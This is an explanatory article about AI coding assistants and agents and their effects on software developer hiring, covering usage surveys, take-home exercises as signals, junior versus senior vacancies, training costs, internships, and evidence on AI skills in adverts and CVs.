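# AI coding assistants and developer hiring: employers' rules on AI use, and the employers and engineers who hold back

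## What coding assistants do and how developers are hired

AI coding assistants suggest, write or explain code while a software developer works. Coding agents take a programming task and carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files and running tests. By 2026 the two together produced a large part of the code that employers had previously hired developers to write, and employers disagree about what that means for hiring. Some want candidates to use AI in interviews, and others forbid it. On the job, some employers require the tools, others restrict them, and some engineers refuse to use them. To follow these disagreements, it helps to know what the tools do, how widely developers use them, and what employers were trying to find out with their existing hiring process.

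### From autocomplete to agents

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers the delivery fee twice. One piece of code adds the fee when the customer fills the basket, and another adds it again if the customer later changes the address. Nobody knows this yet, and the developer who has to fix the problem has never worked on the shop's codebase, the few thousand files that make up the program.

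The first widely used assistants, such as GitHub Copilot from 2021, worked as autocomplete. With these tools, the developer still has to find the cause of the double charge by searching the files for anything about delivery fees, reading them, and placing test orders until the error shows up, which might take an afternoon. The tool helps only once the developer starts typing the correction, when it proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines for the developer to accept or ignore.

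Chat assistants became popular with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. With one of these, the developer can paste a suspicious file into a chat window, describe the double charge and ask for the cause. The model answers in seconds, but it has access only to what the developer puts in the chat. If the second piece of code is in another file, the model may well give a plausible but wrong explanation. The developer also has to copy the proposed fix into the program, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat.

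A developer using an agent such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, might write, "Customers who change their address pay the delivery fee twice. Find the cause, fix it and add a test." The agent searches the codebase, writes a test that reproduces the double charge, edits the code, runs all the tests and tries again if any fail. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The developer still has to describe the problem well and judge the result. For instance, the agent's fix might block any second charge, so that a customer who redirects an order from London to Sydney pays only the London fee, and the tests would still pass if none of them covered that case.

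Developers had noticed this shift from writing code to checking it before agents were common. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, sent professional engineers the same core questions in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for the work that replaced it, which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. These results are based on people's impressions of how they spent their time. Everyone in the study already used the tools, so it doesn't cover developers who had tried them and given up.

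### How many developers use them, and for how much of their code

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers every year since 2011. The share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The newest survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses. Of those who answered the question, 62% view AI tools favourably, and 48% trust the output when they can easily verify it. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. Among AI users, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots. 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

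Stack Overflow reports that 80% of respondents to that survey used AI for at least an hour a day, but the breakdown by hours appears to cover only people who already use AI every day. The yearly series is also hard to extend to 2026 because, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow reworded its question that year and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. In every year, respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, so they are not a random sample of developers.

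JetBrains, which sells programming software, including AI tools, found higher use when it surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It set quotas by region and reweighted the answers so that its own customers would not dominate. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Part of the gap between this and Stack Overflow's 66% probably comes from differences in who answered and what counted as an agent, but most respondents in both surveys used agents.

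JetBrains also asked the same developers what share of last month's work code came entirely from agents, what share they wrote with some AI help, and what share they wrote with none. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47%, 38% and 27%. These add up to 112% because respondents picked ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the midpoints, so the figures are accurate to within several points at best. About 22% of developers get more than 80% of their code from agents, while 23% still write most of theirs by hand. Senior developers are more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code. Developers working mainly in C and C++ write 38% by hand on average, the most of any language group JetBrains describes.

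Individual companies have published their own figures, and Google's is the best known. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote on 22 April 2026 that 75% of new code at Google was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that the figure was 25% in 2024.

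These figures count different things, so they don't establish a trend for the industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that Google's percentage covers Google alone. It also cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, a looser category than Google's. *Google CEO says 75% of new code is AI generated*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, gives a figure of 65% for both Snap and Meta, but Snap's is the share of its new code that it attributes to AI, while Meta's is the share of its engineers that it wants to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, counts pull requests. Agents started over 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in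 March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, though these pull requests were not necessarily accepted.

Even if measured perfectly, the share of code written by AI would not show how much of a developer's job AI has taken over. If a developer still types 100 lines a week and an agent adds 300, the AI share is 75%, even though the developer has not stopped doing anything. The share also leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build, reading the agent's work and throwing some of it away.

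The best evidence on whether the extra code leads to more finished software comes from Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which analysed 300 million recorded work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted assistants and agents at different dates, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes over the same months at firms that had not. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, code review was the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Більше AI-коду* (2026), a Ukrainian trade-press account of what appears to be the same study, reports that added code rose by about 30% after agents arrived, with no statistically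 significant change in the number of completed tasks. This suggests that judging code is becoming the scarce skill, although most of the usual hiring process asks candidates to write code.

### The stages of hiring

The hiring process varies between companies, but it typically begins with an advert listing the duties, programming languages and experience the employer wants. This may deter people who plainly do not fit from applying. A recruiter or software then screens the CVs for relevant jobs, degrees and projects. Screening is quick and cheap, and it shows what applicants have had the chance to do. It shows much less about how well they did it, since an applicant can write "led the redesign of the payment system" whether or not it is true.

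The next stage is usually the first in which the employer sees any code. An online test sets short, automatically marked puzzles to check that the applicant can write a working program before an engineer spends an hour on an interview. A take-home exercise is closer to real work. The candidate builds something small over a few evenings, such as a program that imports bank statements and flags duplicate payments, and an engineer reads the result. Employers wanted to see how someone organises code, tests it and handles awkward cases when they are not being watched or timed.

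In a live coding interview, the candidate solves a problem in front of an engineer while talking it through, typically in about an hour. Interviewers judge more than the finished program. A new graduate told Exponent, a company that prepares candidates for interviews, that a Google interviewer pasted in one vague sentence about splitting a string of text into lines of a given width, then said nothing, to see whether the candidate would ask questions first. The candidate rushed and needed a hint. The live format also gave employers some assurance that the candidate had done the work, which a take-home exercise never could. Google, Meta and Canva have since brought AI tools into some of these interviews.

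A system design interview involves little or no code. The interviewer might ask how to build a ticket-selling site that stays up when a million people arrive at once, and the candidate sketches the parts and defends the choices. Employers use it to test judgement about trade-offs, which people mostly gain by running large systems, so it tends to count for more in senior hiring. Many companies add a behavioural interview about past teamwork. The interviewers then compare notes, and the employer decides whether to make an offer and at what level and pay. By then the employer has learned most of what it will about the candidate's ability, and it mainly learns from the negotiation what else the candidate could get.

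Hiring methods are usually judged by their predictive validity, the correlation between a method's scores and later job performance. Romaniuk (2026) reviews the research in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*. A well-known older analysis put work samples (tests that resemble the job) and structured interviews (the same questions and scoring for everyone) among the best predictors. Researchers can observe job performance only among people who were hired, so they correct their estimates for this, but newer work found that the earlier analyses had corrected too much. Structured interviews still rank high, though Romaniuk warns against treating the older numbers or simple rankings as settled. Romaniuk also cites experiments in which being watched during live coding raised candidates' stress and lowered their performance, so live coding interviews partly measure composure.

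In Romaniuk's own survey, 911 people rated interviews in four periods since 2005, and their ratings suggest that the process has grown longer and more burdensome. The survey deserves less weight than the review because respondents rated periods in which they may never have interviewed. Each respondent also gave identical answers, within each period, to four separate questions about how far interviews differed from the job, which attentive people rarely do.

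### Why a take-home exercise used to work

An employer can learn about an applicant both from an engineer's review of the code in a take-home exercise and from the fact that the applicant finished it. "Job Market Signaling" (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains why finishing is informative. Employers cannot observe ability before they hire, so they infer it from signals they can observe. Spence's main example was education. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, employers could sensibly pay graduates more, as long as studying was easier for able people and only they found it worthwhile. A signal separates strong candidates from weak ones only if the weak ones must spend more money, time or effort to send it.

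The difference in effort also has to be large enough to change what people do. Say that 100 people apply for a job, 30 of them strong and 70 weak. A take-home exercise takes a strong candidate 3 hours and a weak one 12, and both end up with a program that works. Each applicant is willing to spend at most 8 hours to get an interview. Only the strong candidates submit the exercise, so the employer receives 30 submissions and can safely choose ten at random to interview.

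Now an agent does the exercise in 10 minutes for anybody. All 100 applicants submit, so ten chosen at random will include three strong candidates on average, the same as if the employer had set no exercise. Making the task longer does not help, because as long as the agent takes the same time for everyone, either all applicants find the exercise worth doing or none do.

It matters a good deal, then, whether the agent really needs nothing from the person using it. Suppose instead that the candidate has to steer it and catch its mistakes, and that this takes a strong candidate 1 hour and a weak one 4. The weak candidate's cost is still four times as high, but both costs are now below 8 hours, so everybody submits. Here a longer exercise does help:

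| How applicants do the exercise | Strong candidate | Weak candidate | Who submits | Strong candidates among submissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 3 hours | 12 hours | Strong only | 30 of 30 |
| Agent does everything | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Everyone | 30 of 100 |
| Agent needs steering | 1 hour | 4 hours | Everyone | 30 of 100 |
| Agent needs steering, exercise four times as long | 4 hours | 16 hours | Strong only | 30 of 30 |

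The numbers are invented and the model is crude. Real applicants differ in how badly they want the job, and an unemployed weak candidate may spend 12 hours on an exercise when an employed strong one will not spend 3. Real employers also read the code, which helps if a weak candidate's submission is visibly worse. If an agent writes tidy, well-tested code for everyone, employers also learn much less from reading it, unless the exercise contains something the agent gets wrong and a strong candidate would notice, like the delivery fee to Sydney.

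## Deciding whether to hire junior or senior developers

Take-home exercises and coding tests mattered most for junior applicants, who have little past work to show. AI agents have weakened those tests and can also do many of the small tasks that employers used to give juniors. An employer therefore has to decide which level of developer it wants before deciding how to test applicants. American employers have shifted towards experienced developers since late 2022, and economists disagree about how much of the shift AI caused.

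### Junior and senior vacancies

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compares software job adverts from the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from the year after. The data company Lightcast gathered the adverts from more than 50,000 online sources, which cover nearly every vacancy that US employers post online. Vacancies that asked for three years of experience or less counted as junior, and those that asked for four or more counted as senior.

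Employers cut both junior and senior vacancies sharply over that period, so the number of junior adverts would probably have fallen even without ChatGPT. Westby and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much further junior vacancies fell than senior ones. Suppose employers in one city posted 100 junior and 200 senior adverts a month before ChatGPT's release, and 43 junior and 100 senior adverts a month after it. If junior adverts had halved as senior adverts did, there would be 50 of them, so the actual 43 is a relative fall of 14%. Across US cities and job titles, the relative fall was 14–15%.

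The comparison depends on the assumption that junior and senior vacancies would have kept moving together without ChatGPT. They had not clearly diverged before its release, but anything else that hit juniors harder from late 2022 would look the same as an effect of ChatGPT. For example, employers might have stopped hiring inexperienced technical staff of every kind. Mechanical engineers provide a check because their education and pay are similar to developers', but they do more hands-on work with machines, where a language model is less useful. Their junior vacancies show no clear break in November 2022, although the monthly estimates are noisy enough to hide a small one.

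Other computing jobs, such as data science, are a closer comparison. Junior vacancies in those jobs did fall relative to senior ones, by about 14%, and they fell a further 11–13% in software. Together, these estimates imply a relative fall of about 25% in software, well above the 14–15% in the main analysis, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Employers also asked for more experience. The average requirement across software adverts rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Almost all of the increase came from employers asking for more years within the same job titles, rather than advertising more jobs with senior titles such as principal engineer. When Westby and colleagues recalculated the average with the old mix of titles and the new requirements, it rose by 0.35 years, while changing only the mix of titles raised it by 0.01.

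Four extra months is a small change, and AI may not be the reason for it. Earlier research by Modestino and others found that employers raise their requirements when many people are looking for work, as many developers were after the tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023. The relative fall in junior vacancies was also larger at the biggest employers, about 20% compared with 13% elsewhere. Westby and colleagues expected this because large firms adopt new technology more easily, but large tech firms also did much of the pandemic hiring.

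### Young developers on payrolls

Adverts do not show whom employers hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied this using records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on or speed up, and software development is in the most exposed group.

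Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025, and older workers show no comparable gap. It opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs; the rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs did not rise.

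These figures also cover jobs such as bookkeeping and customer service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, based on ADP records, shows developers separately. In October 2026 it showed large declines in employment for developers aged 22–25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers. The youngest group has shrunk by about 20% since ChatGPT's release.

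ADP's clients are not typical of all employers. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 percentage points behind employment in the least exposed jobs in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps were similar, at 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey, so the mismatch is less of a concern for developers than for young workers in general.

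### Hiring at technology companies

Large tech companies have cut entry-level hiring much more than engineering hiring. Northeastern University's *Big tech quietly stopped hiring junior coders and the data proves it* cites an analysis of 12 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, by the venture capital firm SignalFire. Compared with 2019, the companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff, but only 11% fewer engineers. The entry-level figure appears to cover every kind of job, so it doesn't show how much hiring of junior engineers fell.

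*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's analysis of its own workforce, reports that the share of juniors among technical hires shrank as staff came to use agents more. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures from the full report showing that, since early 2025, juniors have gone from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Technical jobs are a wider category than software engineering.

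The share of juniors among a company's hires can fall while their number stays the same. If a company hired 27 juniors among 100 technical staff one year and 27 among 300 the next, their share would fall from 27% to 9%. Token Runner notes that Anthropic tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before, so the number of juniors fell much less than their share did, if it fell at all. Anthropic also sells agents and gains if other employers believe that agents can do junior work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, shortly before an expected share listing.

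### Causes other than AI

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to spend money now for a return later, as employers do when they train juniors. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between the first rate rises and ChatGPT's release.

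Westby and colleagues' comparison removes the effect of interest rates only if rates affected junior and senior hiring equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the role of rates more directly, by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to them. The gap between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the pressure on software firms. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against rates as the cause.

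The end of the pandemic hiring boom is harder to rule out as a cause, since a company that had hired too many developers would have cut back even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using firms with records back to 2018. By mid-2020, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and they have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018 and 2019 level. If hiring had only returned to normal, the fall would have stopped at that level. For developers, the comparison with other computing jobs also helps, because many of the same companies hired for both during the boom. The comparison with mechanical engineers is less useful here, because their employers probably had no boom of that size.

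A change in US tax law might also have discouraged software hiring. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct all their research spending, including the cost of developing software, in the year they spent it. Before then, a company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the US owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

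Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same gap after leaving out technology firms or computer occupations. The tax change therefore can't be the main reason young people have fallen behind in exposed jobs generally, but it could still be the main reason for developers, whom these tests left out. Westby and colleagues' design is better for judging its effect on developers, because the tax change applied to both junior and senior pay. A company short of cash might still have cut its trainees first, but the change also covered mechanical engineers' research work, and their junior vacancies show no clear break.

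The gap has other possible explanations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, it halved from 18 to 9 points. Pandemic disruption to education may account for part of it, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to exposure to remote work, which makes it harder for new staff to learn from colleagues, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap of about 15 points after allowing for remote work, and they suspect the two studies differ because they use different data.

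If AI is responsible, junior employment should have fallen most at the firms that use it. Two studies in the Lab's summary tested this and reached different results. In the US, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that had adopted generative AI fell by about 8% after six quarters, compared with firms that had not, while senior employment did not fall. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The Danish study may have found no link because encouraging staff to use AI is a looser measure of adoption than advertising for someone to integrate it. The American firms that recruited AI specialists may also have been reorganising for other reasons, which could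 have affected junior employment.

The timing also makes ChatGPT a less likely cause of the first drop. Junior software vacancies fell almost as soon as it came out, when it could do far less than later models and few companies had had time to change how they worked. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson finds that the continuous year-on-year decline among young workers in highly exposed jobs began in October 2023. With the broadest set of controls, the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes. Westby and colleagues studied the year after ChatGPT's release, all of which was before 2024. AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for why juniors' prospects have kept worsening since 2024 than for why they began to worsen.

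### Demand for developers overall

Demand for developers as a whole is recovering. SIEPR reports that online adverts for software developers grew faster than adverts for other occupations over the year to mid-2026. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that software's share of all adverts rose in most of six large economies between January 2025 and June 2026, though it kept falling in Germany. The recovery follows a deep fall. Between May 2022, when the labour market peaked, and May 2026, adverts fell furthest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

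The number of young developers on ADP payrolls was still well down in October 2026, so experienced developers have probably gained most from the recovery. An employer that hires only seniors now faces more competition for them.

### Who pays to train the next seniors

Quinn Slack, chief executive of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, argued against hiring juniors in comments to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. If AI can fix small bugs and add small features with little help, Slack asked, "why pay a junior dev to do that instead?" One answer is that juniors became seniors by doing those tasks. The whole industry benefits from this training, but the employer that provides it may gain little.

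Suppose a junior developer costs an employer $120,000 a year, with $90,000 in pay and $30,000 worth of help from senior colleagues. For two years the junior does small tasks worth $100,000 a year, so the employer loses $40,000 in total. After that, the developer's work is worth $200,000 a year to this employer but $180,000 to others, because the developer would first have to learn their codebases. The employer has to pay about $180,000 a year to keep the developer, so it gains about $20,000 a year and breaks even if the developer stays another two years.

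Now an agent does most of the small tasks for very little money, and the junior's work is worth only $40,000 a year. Training costs the employer $160,000, which it would recover only if the developer stayed another eight years. An employer that hires a trained developer instead pays $180,000 and gets work worth $180,000 from the start, so each employer does better by leaving the training to someone else.

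If all of them do so, experienced developers become scarce and their pay rises. The higher pay doesn't solve the problem, because a company that trains its own developers must match it or lose them. The economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that trainees would cover the cost of learning widely useful skills by accepting lower pay while they learned. In this example, the junior would have to work for $30,000 a year instead of $90,000 to make up for the agent. Few graduates could afford that in the cities where most software jobs are. Westby and colleagues are similarly concerned that employers may save money on juniors now and find too few experienced developers later.

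All of this assumes that agents make a junior's work less valuable, but they could make it more valuable. SIEPR cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, and the less experienced ones gained most. A junior who is that much more productive may be worth more than $100,000 a year. But an employer with a fixed list of 40 small fixes a week needs four juniors if each can do ten, and only two if each can do twenty. It will hire more juniors only if cheaper development leads it to build things it otherwise wouldn't have built.

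Agents also make the ability to judge code scarcer than the ability to write it. A developer who has dealt with a mistake like the Sydney delivery fee is more likely to catch the next one. In the payroll data, older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. Wilmers and colleagues likewise report that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasise autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Both findings would favour seniors, although a capable junior can show judgement too. Whether juniors who rely on AI develop judgement more slowly is a separate dispute.

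Companies therefore have the most reason to train juniors if their developers tend to stay for years, or if their codebase is so unusual that even an experienced recruit needs many months to learn it. A start-up that may run out of money in 18 months has little reason to train them.

### Internships as a long interview

Some companies have greatly expanded their hiring of junior developers. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, went from about 100 interns a year to more than 1,000. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, set a goal of hiring 1,111 interns in 2026. Both companies seem willing to train junior developers themselves rather than leave it to other employers.

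An internship is a much smaller commitment than a job, so these intern numbers are weaker evidence of junior hiring than they appear. If each intern stays for four months, 1,000 interns a year amount to about 330 at any one time. Cloudflare's figure is also a play on 1.1.1.1, the address of one of its best-known services, so the company presumably chose it partly for publicity. The number of interns these companies later hire would be a better test of whether they are training future senior developers.

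Internships also help employers select juniors when they learn little from interviewing candidates who use an AI tool. Suppose an employer can't tell which 30 of the 100 applicants in the take-home example are strong. If a junior costs $80,000 a year more than the work is worth, as in the training example, a four-month internship has a net cost of about $27,000. Ten interns picked at random would cost about $270,000 and include three strong developers on average, and four months of working together should be enough to identify them. Hiring all ten outright and deciding after a year would cost $800,000 and lead to seven dismissals on average.

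An intern can use agents throughout without spoiling the assessment, because the employer still sees how the intern describes problems to the agent, which mistakes the intern catches in its output, and whether the code still works a month later. But internships mostly suit students. Someone with a job and a family can seldom leave that job for a four-month trial, so an employer that hires juniors only from among its interns will miss good people.

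Internships also take up the time of senior developers, who have to review what the interns and their agents produce. Code review was already the bottleneck at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, and a company that takes on ten times as many interns will need many more hours of it. It can recover some of that cost by keeping the best interns. If it keeps none of them, their next employers benefit from the few months of training it paid for.

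## Asking for AI skills in job adverts and reading them on CVs

About half of developer adverts now mention AI, and applicants respond by putting AI skills on their CVs. Researchers have tested whether this helps them get interviews by asking people to choose between invented candidates and by sending invented applications to real employers. The two methods have given different results.

### What the adverts ask for

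In April 2026, more than 47% of software development adverts on the job site Indeed mentioned AI (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing...*). The share in Ireland was 48% (techbuzzireland, 2026, *Indeed 2026 Trends Report*). Indeed Hiring Lab found that only 4.2% of adverts across all US occupations mentioned AI at the end of 2025. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the growth in US software adverts between May 2025 and May 2026.

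An advert can mention AI without asking for any skill with coding tools. The job might be to build a fraud-detection model rather than to use Claude Code every day as a web developer, or the company might merely call itself "AI-first". Indeed Hiring Lab examined how US adverts for all kinds of jobs used AI terms between July 2024 and June 2025. About 52% of the adverts that mentioned AI were about building it or using it directly, 14% were about using it to recruit staff, and roughly a quarter gave little idea of what the employer had in mind. Nearly 74% used the bare term "AI", while 2% named ChatGPT. Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, told Axios in *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI". Developer adverts are probably clearer than most, since technology jobs were among those whose adverts most often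 mentioned AI in connection with building or using it.

Some adverts name the tools. LeadDev's *AI-first hiring is everywhere and it's not slowing down* (2025) reports that the security company Abnormal AI asked applicants for a senior engineering job to be familiar with "AI development tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, or Claude". By April 2026, one employer was advertising for an intern comfortable "developing software with coding agents", one of many examples in *What employers expect software engineers to do with AI* (2026), by the careers site Corvi. Corvi found that employers who ask for these skills often also require engineers to review and test what the AI produces. Some also want engineers to maintain shared prompts, measure how much the tools help, or train colleagues to use them.

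Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many developer adverts require experience with AI coding assistants. The closest is *AI Fluency Hiring Demand Jumps 24% to 36%*, in which the software vendor Thunderbit counted hiring posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Thunderbit found Claude and Claude Code named 29 times in the May 2026 thread, compared with 8 times for Cursor and 6 for Copilot. The sample is small and skewed towards the kind of company that recruits on Hacker News, so the 36% in the title could be well off for developer jobs in general.

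Asking for familiarity with a coding tool can't rule out many applicants. If JetBrains is right that 90% of professional developers use agents at least weekly, then at most one applicant in ten would fail the requirement, and that applicant could learn the basics before the interview. But the wording also affects who applies. Shrivu Shankar, an engineer at Abnormal AI, told LeadDev that the company included it to show what kind of employer it was, and that candidates had self-selected accordingly. Moonvalley, which builds video-generation models, advertised for a "vibe coder", someone who programs by describing what they want in ordinary language. The job was a normal engineering position, and the company's chief executive said the title was meant to attract engineers who were keen on AI.

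Employers that want this kind of sorting can get it with little effort, but those that only want competent developers may lose some by implying that enthusiasm for AI is part of the job.

### Why AI adverts offer higher pay

Adverts that ask for AI skills offer higher pay, but estimates of the premium vary widely. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) cites a finding by Bone and others (2025) that these adverts offered about 20% more than comparable ones. The consultancy PwC puts the global average at 62% in *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026). For the UK, it reports 34.2%, up from 11% in 2024, in *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). It would be surprising if the value of the skills had tripled that quickly, and a change in which jobs the adverts were for seems at least as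 likely an explanation.

Adverts that mention AI skills can offer higher average pay even if no employer pays extra for those skills. Suppose a bank and an insurer each post 100 adverts for developers. The bank pays $160,000 for every job and mentions AI in 60 of its adverts, while the insurer pays $120,000 for every job and mentions AI in 20. The 80 adverts that mention AI offer $150,000 on average and the other 120 offer about $133,000, a premium of 12.5%. A developer at the insurer who learned to use Claude Code would get no raise for it, and moving to the bank would bring the same raise with or without that skill.

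Comparing adverts from the same employer solves this problem. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, had enough data to do this, with 53 million US adverts from 2020 to 2024. They first looked at every skill, AI or not, that employers had begun to request since about 2010. Adverts that listed at least one of these skills offered about 6.5% more pay than others after adjusting for occupation, industry, county and year. The premium fell to about 4.4% among adverts from the same employer in the same year, and to 2.4% when the adverts also had to match on the exact combination of occupation, industry and county. So nearly two thirds of the original premium came from differences between jobs and employers.

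Koll and colleagues found a premium of about 9% for skills in building AI tools and about 4% for skills in using them. The 4% figure is the better guide for an ordinary developer who works with a coding assistant, but it covers all occupations, and the data end in 2024, before agents such as Claude Code were available.

Even the 4% may not come from the skill itself. An employer may mention AI mainly in adverts for its more demanding jobs, which would pay more anyway. In Indeed's data, 71% of the recent growth in US software adverts came from senior roles, which overlap with the roles that have AI in the title. The people who get these jobs may also be better developers in ways the adverts don't list. And the advertised salary isn't always what the employer pays. To measure the value of the skill alone, researchers would need applicants who differ only in that skill. Experiments with invented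 CVs can provide such applicants, but these experiments measure interview invitations rather than pay.

### Choosing between two invented candidates

Stephany and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in August and September 2025. They recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 921 were in the UK and 729 in the US. The other 75 were presumably in Germany, which the study's abstract also mentions.

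Each participant recruited for one of three jobs: office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. They saw between 10 and 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose which candidate in each pair they would rather invite to an interview, making 22,195 choices in all. One CV in the pair had one of five versions, assigned at random:

- no mention of AI skills
- AI skills that the candidate simply listed, with supporting lines in the job history
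- an AI certificate from LinkedIn Learning
- an online AI certificate from a university, such as Oxford
- an AI certificate from a technology company, such as IBM

For software engineers, the skills included AI-assisted debugging, writing prompts for code, building applications on language models, and machine learning with PyTorch, a software library for training models.

When two software engineers were otherwise evenly matched, participants chose the one with self-reported AI skills about 60% of the time. If that candidate also had a LinkedIn certificate for those skills, participants chose them 71–72% of the time.

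A figure of 60% means that the rival with no AI skills still won 40% of comparisons. It could arise even if most recruiters didn't care about AI. If 80 recruiters in 100 chose at random and the other 20 always chose the candidate with AI skills, that candidate would win, on average, 40 of the random choices and all 20 of the others, for a total of 60.

In these evenly matched pairs, the candidate with AI skills had something extra on the CV, and the rival had no other certificate to make up for it. Some participants may have preferred the fuller CV, in which case a certificate in database design might have worked just as well. Stephany and colleagues did give some rivals a certificate unrelated to AI (for software engineers, one in Amazon's cloud services), but only when the candidate with AI skills was older or less educated. The 60% and 71–72% therefore probably overstate how much recruiters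 value AI skills in particular.

The extra line on the CV did not help candidates for every job equally, which suggests that AI itself had some influence. For graphic designers, self-reported AI skills made almost no difference, and the candidate with a certificate was chosen about 55–62% of the time. When participants explained their views in their own words, 44% of those hiring designers were negative about AI skills, compared with 22% of those hiring software engineers.

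It is odd that self-reported skills helped at all, because in Spence's signalling theory employers should learn nothing from a claim that anyone can make without effort. Recruiters may have assumed that a false claim would be exposed at the interview, or that people who mention AI are quicker to adopt new tools. They also risked nothing by believing the claim, because they would never work with the person they chose.

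### Older and less educated engineers

Participants preferred younger engineers. When neither candidate had AI skills, they chose a 60-year-old engineer over one aged about 32 38% of the time. AI skills offset much of this disadvantage, but Stephany and colleagues report part of the result as regression coefficients, which need some interpretation.

Listing self-reported AI skills multiplied an older engineer's odds of being chosen by about 2.6. Odds are the chance that a participant chooses a candidate divided by the chance that they don't, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. The 2.6 comes from the coefficient of 0.97, which measures a change in log odds and converts to a multiple as e^0.97.

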